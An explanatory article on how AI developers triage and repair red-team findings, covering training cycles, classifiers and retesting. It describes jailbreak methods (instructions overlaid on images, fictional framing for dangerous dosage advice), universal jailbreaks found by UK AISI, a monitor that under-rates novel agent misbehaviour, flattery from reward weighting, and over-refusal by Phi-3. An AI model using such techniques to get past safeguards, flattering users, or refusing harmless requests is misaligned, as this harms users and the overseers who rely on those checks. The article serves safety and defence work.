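# How the cost and timing of repairs decide which AI red-team findings get fixed

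## What does it take to fix a problem found by red-teaming?

AI red-teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to learn where it fails. Testers act both as attackers who want the system to misbehave and as ordinary users who stumble into bad behaviour. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

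A red-team finding is a reproducible fault that testers provoke on purpose, such as a prompt that gets a model to give prohibited help. A useful write-up includes more than the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues record the system under test, the kind of person the tester imitated, the steps that reproduce the attack, the weakness behind it and the harm that could follow. In one of their cases, a model that accepts images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers overlaid the malicious instructions on an image. Many findings are jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

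Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the job and the resources to repair them. The confirmed findings that nobody has yet repaired make up the backlog.

### How developers make a model, and what surrounds it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A computer sets the weights during pre-training, adjusting them step by step until the model predicts a huge body of text well. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of answering questions.

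Post-training, which comes after pretraining, shapes how a model responds. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, it then writes its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals matters a great deal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. By OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked good alone had together weakened the main signal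 holding flattery in check. One of those changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A training cycle runs from the start of work on one model version to the start of work on the next.

People use an AI model through a product, which adds other layers around the model. A system prompt (some products call it a developer prompt) gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's text. Safety classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, check requests or answers and can block them. Access rules set who may use what, and monitoring detects misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also includes sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off environment. A developer can make two products from one model by changing these layers. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released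 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model. It put Fable 5 on general release with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

### Why there is no faulty line

A programmer who receives a bug report can look for the faulty line and edit it. One of the Microsoft cases was an ordinary software bug. An AI video service ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing component, which let an attacker use a crafted video file to reach the service's internal resources. The service's developers installed a secure version and isolated the component. The same red team attributed the picture jailbreak to insufficient safety training. In that case there is no faulty line to edit, because the model's tendency to comply comes from its weights, which are produced by training.

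According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers who find a prompt that works may not know how often it works, or how often similar prompts would, and they have little insight into why it works. Whether the answer counts as harmful can also be a matter of judgement that takes a detailed policy to settle. They contrast this with traditional security vulnerabilities, which are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate. Anthropic makes a similar comparison, saying that no software is immune to vulnerabilities but that they are easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

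Developers sometimes trace a fault to its cause. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this harmless habit to a reward signal designed to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal favoured answers containing the creature words. This is about as close as a model gets to having a faulty line of code, but removing the signal could not fix a model that had already trained on it. The reward had applied only under the Nerdy setting, but the habit had spread to answers without it, and OpenAI found many goblins in the example answers for the later GPT-5.5.

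### Where a repair can go

A model fix repairs a fault by changing the weights. An interim measure is a change outside the weights, such as an instruction, a filter or an access limit, that reduces the fault until a model fix is ready. Developers can intervene in the following places, listed roughly from slowest to fastest.

| Place | What the repair changes | What happens to the fault |
|---|---|---|
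| Training data and rewards | What the next version learns | Can remove it, from the next version on |
| Small weight changes | The current model, through a short extra round of training | Can remove it, or only weaken it for phrasings close to the training examples |
| Safety classifier | Which requests and answers get through | Hides it; the model itself would still give the bad answer |
| System prompt | The standing instructions the model receives | Hides it while the instruction stays in place and works |
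| Rollback | Which model version users get | Takes it away only if the earlier version lacked it |
| Access limits | Who can use the model or a feature | Hides it from the people shut out |

Developers often use several of these at once. OpenAI removed the goblin-friendly reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, both of which are among the slower repairs in the table, and it retired the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone understood the cause, so OpenAI added a developer-prompt instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. It then published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. This is strong evidence that a system prompt can hide a fault without fixing it.

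The ranking of fixes by speed is only approximate. After an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback, which returns users to an earlier model version. The full rollback took around 24 hours and also removed whatever the update had improved. Access limits can take effect immediately, but they can block far more people than intended. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

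Developers can release small weight changes between major versions. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI built an automated attacker to search for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in a web page or email to hijack an AI agent. After the attacker found a new class of them, OpenAI trained its Atlas browser agent against such attacks and released the new model to all Atlas users, along with stronger safeguards around it.

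"Can remove" in the table may be too strong. Microsoft put its small Phi-3 models through several rounds of red-teaming and retraining, then measured the effect on the red team's own prompts. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that harmful content fell by 75% on average, which is a large drop but leaves a quarter of it in place after a thorough process. "Interim" can also mislead, since Anthropic's classifiers are a standing layer of defence that it expects to keep updating.

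### One finding, from report to closed case

In an invented example, a user asks a general-purpose chatbot whether it is safe to take extra sleeping medicine after drinking, and the chatbot warns against it and suggests asking a pharmacist. A tester then asks for a short story in which a nurse answers the same question for a patient, and the nurse's lines contain confident, dangerous advice.

The first step is to reproduce the problem. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad answer proves little. Suppose the tester runs the story prompt 50 times and gets 31 unsafe answers (62%), while 50 runs of the direct question produce none. The fictional framing clearly triggers the unsafe answers. The tester also tries a film script, a letter from a doctor and a different medicine to see how widely the problem occurs.

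In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) offers rewards for reports of hijacked agents only if the behaviour recurs at least 50% of the time. That threshold is sensible for paying outside researchers, but it would be too high for judging faults in health advice. If 10,000 people a week sent a prompt that failed only 2% of the time, about 200 of them would get a dangerous answer.

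Next, someone has to rate the finding. For cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic proposes four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could find it. The resulting scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, IT Brief New Zealand reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has since released its own first framework, also for cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

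Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to a range of other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, so it judged the jailbreak minor.

The medication finding doesn't fit such a scale well. The technique is easy to discover and takes one prompt, but it gives attackers no new ability, and the person at risk is the user. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who did not go looking for it. Experts may also disagree about the answers. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged its models' replies to people in distress agreed with each other 71–77% of the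 time. Suppose the raters settle on "serious, but no emergency".

The team then has to choose a repair. It could add a line to the system prompt within a day, or it could train a classifier to catch dosage advice inside stories. For the classifier, it would have to decide on a safety margin, which is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic can adjust this margin, and it set a larger one for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, which here would include requests from novelists and nursing students. The team chooses the system prompt for now and a model fix for later.

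To fix the model, pharmacists and writers produce example answers in which the story carries on and the nurse gives sound advice. They add many harmless stories that mention medicines, so that the model does not learn to avoid the subject. Engineers may also adjust a reward signal so that dangerous advice scores badly no matter who gives it. Microsoft took a similar approach with Phi-3. Its staff turned risks reported by the red team into new training data, mixed it with ordinary preference data, and used it for fine-tuning or preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), whichever worked better.

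A retest checks that the repair works against the original finding and variants of it. If the story prompt now fails once in 50 runs but the film script still fails nine times, the examples were too narrow, and the team goes back to write more. Testers also look for regressions (behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it) and over-refusal (refusing or blocking harmless requests). They need to run all these tests with the system prompt line switched off, or they cannot tell which of the two repairs is working.

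Test results can overstate how well a fix works. In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a new technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did.

Before release, OpenAI puts a candidate model through automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The flattering GPT-4o update went through this process. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched it. This is a good reason to keep the prompts from a closed case. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI often turns a known failure into a fixed set of tests and tracks the results across model generations.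 So the nurse stories join the permanent tests, and when the new version passes them without the added line in the system prompt, somebody deletes that line. The case is then closed, though a tester could reopen it by finding the same problem with a different request, such as one for a song.

Three things determine how much of this work a developer does. The first is delay, because the example answers may be ready long before a training run can include them. The second is limited capacity, because other findings need the same pharmacists, engineers and testing time. The third is damage to the model's other behavior, because a model trained heavily on examples about fictional nurses may refuse requests from novelists or get worse at something nobody thought to test.

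## Why do fixes to the model wait for the next training run?

The corrected nurse stories affect a model only when a developer trains it on them, and developers usually train on a whole batch of changes at once.

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over roughly the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks. Each update needed new post-training. Staff often tested many minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it for launch. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was one of these combinations and included fresher data and changes to the handling of user feedback and memory.

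Releases seem to have become more frequent since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August release, came out about a month after the July versions of the same models. But a short gap between releases helps only if the fix is ready before training starts.

### Why one finding rarely gets its own run

A model fix usually changes what goes into post-training, such as the example answers or the rewards. The change has no effect until somebody runs post-training again and tests the result.

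Most of that work costs about the same whether the run carries one change or twenty. For example, if a run and its tests cost 100 units and preparing each change costs 2 more, a single fix costs 102 units, while twenty fixes together cost 140, or 7 each. Fixing the nurse stories alone would have to be very urgent to justify paying more than 14 times as much.

Separate training runs are also hard to combine. Suppose one team repairs the nurse stories in its copy of a model and another team repairs the picture jailbreak in a second copy. The developer then has two models, each with one of the faults. To get a model with neither, it has to train on both sets of examples and test again.

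Bundling changes makes it harder to tell which one caused a new problem, as OpenAI found with the flattery update. This is a reason for smaller releases, but it rarely justifies a full training run for each finding. Developers do make exceptions, including short extra rounds of training like the one OpenAI gave its Atlas browser agent.

A run that has started is hard to change because the stages come in order. Once the model has finished supervised fine-tuning, engineers can use new example answers for that stage only by repeating it. They can change a reward signal partway through reinforcement learning, but the model has already learned from the old one. Earlier tests of each adjustment are also less informative about a model trained under two sets of rewards. The amount of work a restart would waste depends on how far the run has got, which developers seldom publish.

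### The goblins, from first report to workaround

OpenAI's trouble with a model that kept mentioning goblins is the best-documented case of a fix missing a training run. Staff and users noticed the habit in ordinary use, so it isn't strictly a red-team finding. It was also harmless, which probably explains why so much detail is public, since a company loses little by explaining a harmless fault. A developer would presumably have moved faster on a dangerous one.

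In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, although OpenAI thinks the habit may have started earlier.

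At the time this didn't look especially alarming to OpenAI. That seems fair, because a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare.

A few months later GPT-5.4 came out, and both users and staff noticed a bigger jump in goblin mentions. This time the analysts found that the mentions clustered in answers to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

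The Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, was part of the explanation. But mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training. Staff used Codex to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. That comparison led them to the reward for the Nerdy style.

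That left the goblins in ordinary answers, where the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked how often the words came up during training, both with the Nerdy prompt and without it. They remained much rarer without the prompt, but the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. With invented numbers, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 2% to 4%, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%. OpenAI concluded that the model had carried the style over from its Nerdy training.

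The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because developers reuse models' answers as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers happen to mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and training on them makes the model mention goblins even more.

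The goblins in GPT-5.5's example answers fit this loop. Staff also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appearing as tics, while most of the frogs were legitimate. OpenAI did not work out how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from these examples and how much from the reward, so the loop is plausible but only partly supported. If it is right, a fault can get worse while it waits in the backlog, and removing the reward isn't enough, because the data also needs cleaning by a method that can tell irrelevant mentions of creatures from relevant ones.

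OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The repairs to the rewards and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers from the comparison. OpenAI didn't explain why it continued the run, but restarting a large training run over a harmless figure of speech would have been hard to defend.

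Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI then added its developer-prompt instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of all six tic creatures and every other animal or creature "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The ban is much broader than the fault, so a programmer who enjoys the occasional animal metaphor loses those as well.

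The instruction worked only where OpenAI had put it. Arena, a site where people compare different models' answers, doesn't use the instruction, and goblins and similar creatures became more common in GPT-5.5's answers there. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* also mentions complaints from users of OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a person's computer.

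### Did the next models lose the habit?

There seems to be no public count of how often the models after GPT-5.5 mention goblins. The repair should have worked for any model that began training after OpenAI had removed the reward and cleaned the data, but that is a prediction that someone would have to test.

A fix might also reach different products at different times. According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August 2026, while Codex stayed on the July versions. A fix that first appeared in the August models would have reached ChatGPT's users but not yet Codex's, even though the goblins had caused the most trouble in Codex.

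Testing whether a fix has worked is harder than it seems. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes about an hour of experiments on the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Its author asked each model to name a creature starting with G, to pick a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", and to suggest topics for a conversation about fantasy and adventure. Each model answered each question ten times with no system prompt and ten times with the Codex system prompt. GPT-5.5 did not mention a goblin in any of its 60 answers. Without a system prompt, the older GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times out of ten to the creature question and eight times out of ten to the favourite-word question.

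The author took this as evidence against training as the cause of the habit, but OpenAI's explanation soon pointed to training. The questions were reasonable but poor at bringing out the fault, because GPT-5.5 put goblins into metaphors in the middle of answers about something else, and a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. A few clean results from a later model would therefore be very weak evidence that the habit was gone. A convincing check would count how often words like "goblin" appear in a large sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did when it found the problem.

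### Several rounds before release

Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models in 2024 shows what happens when a developer puts the repairs before the release. The models were small, with 3.8 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion weights, and the smallest could run on a phone. Microsoft called its method a "break-fix" cycle, and *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* sets out five stages:

1. Staff assembled safety data. They adapted public datasets, in some cases by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers, and added the new data based on the red team's reports.
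2. They put the model through post-training on the safety data and ordinary data together.
3. They ran automated tests for safety and general quality on several versions of the model, each trained on a different mix of data, and picked the candidates worth attacking.
4. An independent red team attacked those candidates.
5. Staff listed the weaknesses that the tests and the red team had found, and started again with new data.

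The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. A low-skilled one simply asked for harmful content, while an intermediate one tried published jailbreaks, disguised requests in simple codes or steered the model gradually toward harmful content. The team tried each approach in single prompts and in conversations of five or eight turns. Software did much of the work, including playing the attacker in some of the conversations, and people checked the scores.

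After several rounds, harmful content on the red team's own prompts had fallen by 75%. The results were less dramatic in comparisons with other small models. In simulated conversations where one AI system tried to talk the model out of its rules, 10.7% to 12.3% of the Phi-3 models' answers counted as at least slightly harmful, compared with 11.4% for Google's Gemma, 13.0% for Meta's Llama 3 and 15.6% for Mistral. When the attacker asked for a summary of harmful material, Llama 3 did better than all three Phi-3 models. The Phi-3 models also refused between 12% and 26% of a set of harmless prompts, a drawback of the method, while Llama 3 refused 2.4%.

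Microsoft says that repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. This is plausible, but the before-and-after comparison can't establish it, because part of the benefit may come from having more safety data by the end. Testing the claim would require training a second copy of the model in a single round, on all the same data, and comparing the two.

The method did solve the waiting problem. A weakness found in one round went into the data for the next, and no user was exposed to it in the meantime. This was easier for Microsoft than it would be for the developer of a very large model, because retraining a small model costs far less. Repairs before release are also worth more for an open model like Phi-3, because the developer can't roll back copies people have downloaded or put a filter in front of them.

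The next step looked much more like an ordinary bundle. In June 2024, Microsoft released a retrained version of Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three models, two months after the original. Microsoft's *Announcing Phi-3 fine-tuning, new generative AI models, and other Azure AI updates* presents this mainly as an improvement in reasoning and following instructions. The version that handles shorter texts scored 52.3 on one test of producing data in a set format, up from 11.5. On safety, Microsoft repeated the 75% figure and gave no separate result for the retrained model.

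### One large batch or many small ones

Saving findings up for one big retraining delays fixes. It can also fill the batch with near-copies of one attack, because testers who attack the same unrepaired model for months tend to keep using whatever works.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had this problem in 2022 while trying to build a classifier that would catch every story continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors used special software to write passages that fooled the classifier, and engineers trained it on the results. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* says that the team updated the classifier only once while the contractors were using the final version of the software. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The team thought that if it had collected many small batches and retrained after each, the classifier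 might have quickly learned to resist the popular tricks, and the contractors would have had to find others.

A hypothetical example shows how much the timing of retraining could matter. Testers write 1,000 attacks, and 700 of them use the same trick. If the developer retrains once at the end, it has 300 examples of other attacks. If it also retrains after the first 100 attacks, 70 of which use the trick, and this stops the trick from working, the next 900 attacks all have to use something else. Together with the 30 other attacks from the first batch, that makes 930. Seventy examples may not be enough to stop the trick, in which case the advantage shrinks.

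Redwood Research called its own view "informed speculation", and its results have other possible explanations. The classifier was a small model, and it had hardly learned from the roughly 6,000 attacks it was trained on. At the ordinary threshold, it rated more than 99% of a held-out set of software-assisted attacks as harmless, although people had labelled 79% of the similar attacks in the training set as injurious. If the model was too small to learn from them, ten rounds of training might have failed as well. Another possible explanation is that the contractors had written mostly borderline cases. After the project, a team member needed only about 40 minutes to write a plainly gruesome passage that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Redwood also asked whether fewer, more varied batches would work just as well.

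For a large model, the argument supports retesting between batches more than constant retraining. A developer that can't afford another training run can still tell its testers to stop collecting examples of a known trick and look for other weaknesses.

### What sets the length of the wait

The wait for a model fix depends mostly on when in the training cycle a finding arrives and whether anyone knows its cause. In a hypothetical example, a developer starts work on a new version every ten weeks, stops accepting new training data at the end of week 3, and launches at the end of week 10.

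| What happens | Fix ready | Version it joins | Wait from the report to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report in week 2, and the examples are ready at once | Week 2 | First, launching in week 10 | 8 weeks |
| Report in week 4, and the examples are ready at once | Week 4 | Second, launching in week 20 | 16 weeks |
| Report in week 2, but finding the cause takes 12 weeks | Week 14 | Third, launching in week 30 | 28 weeks |

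If a finding arrives two weeks later, the wait doubles. A slow investigation lengthens the wait even more, because the fix is ready one week after the second version has closed to new data. So a developer can gain more by shortening its investigations by a week than by shortening training by a week, if that week falls just before the deadline.

The fix for the nurse stories would probably wait only for the next scheduled training run. The model lacks good examples of medical advice inside fiction, and pharmacists can start writing them right away, without a full explanation of the fault. The goblin fix had to wait for an explanation first. OpenAI measured the rise in November and found the first link to the cause about four months later. A thorough search in November might have found the Nerdy reward before GPT-5.5 began training, although the clue may have been weaker then. OpenAI says the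 investigation produced new tools for auditing how its models behave, which should shorten the next search.

Engineers can also train against a symptom without knowing where it comes from. In November they could have added thousands of example answers without goblins. But in the reinforcement learning that followed, the Nerdy reward would still have favoured answers with goblins.

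## What do fixes compete for?

Many fixes aren't ready in time for a training run because the people and machines needed to prepare them are busy with other findings or new features.

### Specialists

Diagnosing a fault requires people who know a model's training well enough to guess where the fault came from. Developers rarely publish how long this takes for red-team findings. The closest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes two tests built from problems OpenAI had encountered. One has 41 bugs from research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The other has 20 problems, such as unexplained drops in performance, that each took a team more than a day to solve. None were red-team findings, and OpenAI probably chose hard cases, so a typical diagnosis may be quicker.

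AI models can take over part of this work. GPT-5.5's median score on the 41 bugs was 50.5%, but the best of the three models OpenAI compared on the 20 harder problems scored only 5.8%. Those results are from April 2026, and newer models probably do better.

Some findings also need subject experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI systems are good at judging whether an answer contains hate speech but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where Microsoft's red team turned to human experts. In the nurse example, the same pharmacist may have to rate the finding, write the corrected answers and check the retest.

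Limited reviewing time affects which cases people see when OpenAI monitors its own coding agents. An AI monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To test how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI reran it with one known category at a time removed from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. A new and serious kind of misbehaviour would therefore often be rated just below the level that people mainly review. OpenAI says it is building extra stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

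A developer can move staff from other work to fixes. In the month before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic transferred people from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Without the starting number, outsiders can't tell whether that meant ten more people or a hundred. The teams they came from presumably got less done that month. Anthropic has since announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers report security flaws. Both will probably bring in more findings to check.

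### Examples and labels

Training examples usually need labels, which are judgements of how good each answer is, and even well-meaning labellers can get these wrong. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an experiment at OpenAI in which some labellers ranked replies to people talking about self-harm. They preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped anyone in another country. Correcting such mistakes often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

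Labels also go out of date, because each one records whether an answer followed the policy at the time. Suppose a developer's policy is to refuse every question about mixing medicine and alcohol, and labellers score 5,000 answers accordingly. The developer then decides the model should give a standard safety warning instead. The refusals that scored highest are now wrong, and training on them would teach the model the old policy. If the developer mixes old and new labels, the model gets contradictory training. Mu and colleagues trained one model with outdated safety data, and it refused too many harmless requests.

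To fix this, the researchers replaced most of the human labelling with rules. They split the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A second AI system, the grader, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The rules then rank the answers. When the model should refuse, the best answer apologises briefly and declines, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and an answer that gives the prohibited help ranks last. When the policy changes, the researchers can edit the rules instead of relabelling thousands of answers.

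People labelled only 518 answers to tune the grader. For comparison, OpenAI also trained a model on human safety labels, for which experienced labellers rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 ratings in total. The saving in effort was smaller than the gap between 518 and 27,000, because each of the 518 answers needed several yes-or-no labels.

| Safety training | Answers without prohibited content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
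|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the two percentages and sits closer to the lower one. The rules scored highest on it, but the model trained on human labels was the safest of the three, and a developer worried about a very dangerous topic might prefer it. The evidence is also fairly thin, because only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal and OpenAI's own researchers judged the answers, though without knowing which model had written them.

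The cheaper labels required a larger, more expensive model as the grader. The smallest grader model Mu and colleagues tried judged the statements correctly 43.8% of the time, while the largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, was correct 93.6% of the time. The researchers also sorted 1,338 test prompts by hand, more than twice the number of answers they had labelled for the grader.

According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4 and can update the rules quickly without extensive retraining. The reward itself can be updated that way, but the chatbot still has to go through reinforcement learning with the new rules, so the method saves labels but still requires waiting for a training run. OpenAI also says that rules work less well for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, and that fewer human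 checks could amplify a biased grader's mistakes. In the nurse stories, a rule can cover whether the nurse recommends a dangerous dose, but people may still have to judge whether the story is any good.

To train GPT-5.6 against biological misuse, OpenAI combined real conversations with synthetic examples and examples it built from threat scenarios, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It added more data where earlier models had refused too much or too little. It also labels many test answers automatically.

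Automatic labels still take up staff time when they are wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, which looked like a regression. Staff had to investigate before anyone could decide that there was nothing to fix. They found that requests to translate hateful text had caused the low score, and OpenAI's policy allows such translations.

### Rewards

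Some fixes also need a change to the rewards, as the goblins did. In the rule-based method, the total reward for an answer is:

*total reward = ordinary reward + (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...*

The ordinary reward comes from a model trained to predict which answers people find helpful. Most of the features are the grader's estimates of how likely particular statements are to be true, and the weights set how much each one counts. A computer compares pairs of answers and adjusts the weights until the better answer beats the worse one by at least one point.

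In an invented example, the ordinary reward gives a nurse story with dangerous advice 2.0 and one with sound advice 1.5, because the dangerous story reads better. The team adds a feature that is 1 when the nurse gives dangerous advice and 0 otherwise. With a weight of −1 on that feature, the dangerous story drops to 1.0. The sound story now scores higher, but only by half a point, so the computer keeps adjusting the weight. At −1.5, the dangerous story drops to 0.5 and the gap reaches one point.

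Mu and colleagues could fit the weights on an ordinary laptop in a couple of minutes. Most of the effort goes into choosing the statements and refining the grader's instructions by hand. They used between 18 and 23 features for each type of response, but at first they got poor results on the gentler refusals meant for people talking about self-harm. They improved these results by training on more prompts about self-harm.

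There seem to be no public figures for how many people at any laboratory do this work. The work is hard to hand to a newcomer because adding a new reward signal in training can weaken an old one, as happened when GPT-4o started flattering its users.

### Computing time and test runs

Finding faults uses a lot of computing time before anyone starts to repair them. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would keep a thousand of these chips busy for about a month. OpenAI could have used the same computing time to train models or serve customers.

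OpenAI could also test its repairs against the jailbreaks the search found. During the first internal campaign, the best one succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that jailbreak succeeded on none, though attacks that the search missed might still work.

Measuring rare faults takes very large tests. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would break its harassment policy. A tester who wanted to see ten violations would need about 116,000 turns, and about as many again from the repaired model to tell whether the rate had changed much.

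Long tasks are expensive to test for a different reason, which is that they can use so many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.5 a simulated corporate network to attack. It allowed up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, or up to a billion in total for one model on one exercise. Performance was still improving at the limit, so a tester with a lower limit would have underestimated the model. This test measured ability, but a retest of a safeguard against long attacks could have the same problem.

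Tests need staff too. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one web security benchmark because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its own systems. Tests can also become too easy. When scores on an older set levelled off near the top, OpenAI had to build a harder set from conversations its models had handled badly. Like labels, test results go out of date. OpenAI warns against comparing GPT-5.6's scores with those in earlier documents because its policies, graders and data keep changing.

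### Outside testers

A developer can retest its own repairs, but the people who built a repair may think mostly of the attacks they built it to stop. Outside testers are more likely to try other attacks.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards before the model's launch in April 2026. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that drew prohibited answers to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version AISI received had a configuration problem. AISI therefore could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and GPT-5.5 launched without that check.

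According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the configuration problem was in the "deployed version", which would mean that customers were using a faulty system. But OpenAI refers only to the version provided to AISI, and its account is probably safer to follow, since The Decoder was summarising the case second-hand.

Some evidence suggests that the final safeguards were better. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak from its separate campaigns with other outside testers. This does not establish that it would have blocked AISI's. AISI found its jailbreak in only six hours, so a retest might not have taken much longer, but a setup error prevented the retest.

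OpenAI and AISI went through several rounds of attack and repair on GPT-5.6. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. A retest can therefore add to the backlog even when the original repair works.

Suitable testers are scarce partly because they need training and trust. Four private firms spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see the classifiers' decisions as they happened, access that would be very useful to a real attacker. It chose firms that had worked on earlier launches, so they already knew its rules. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

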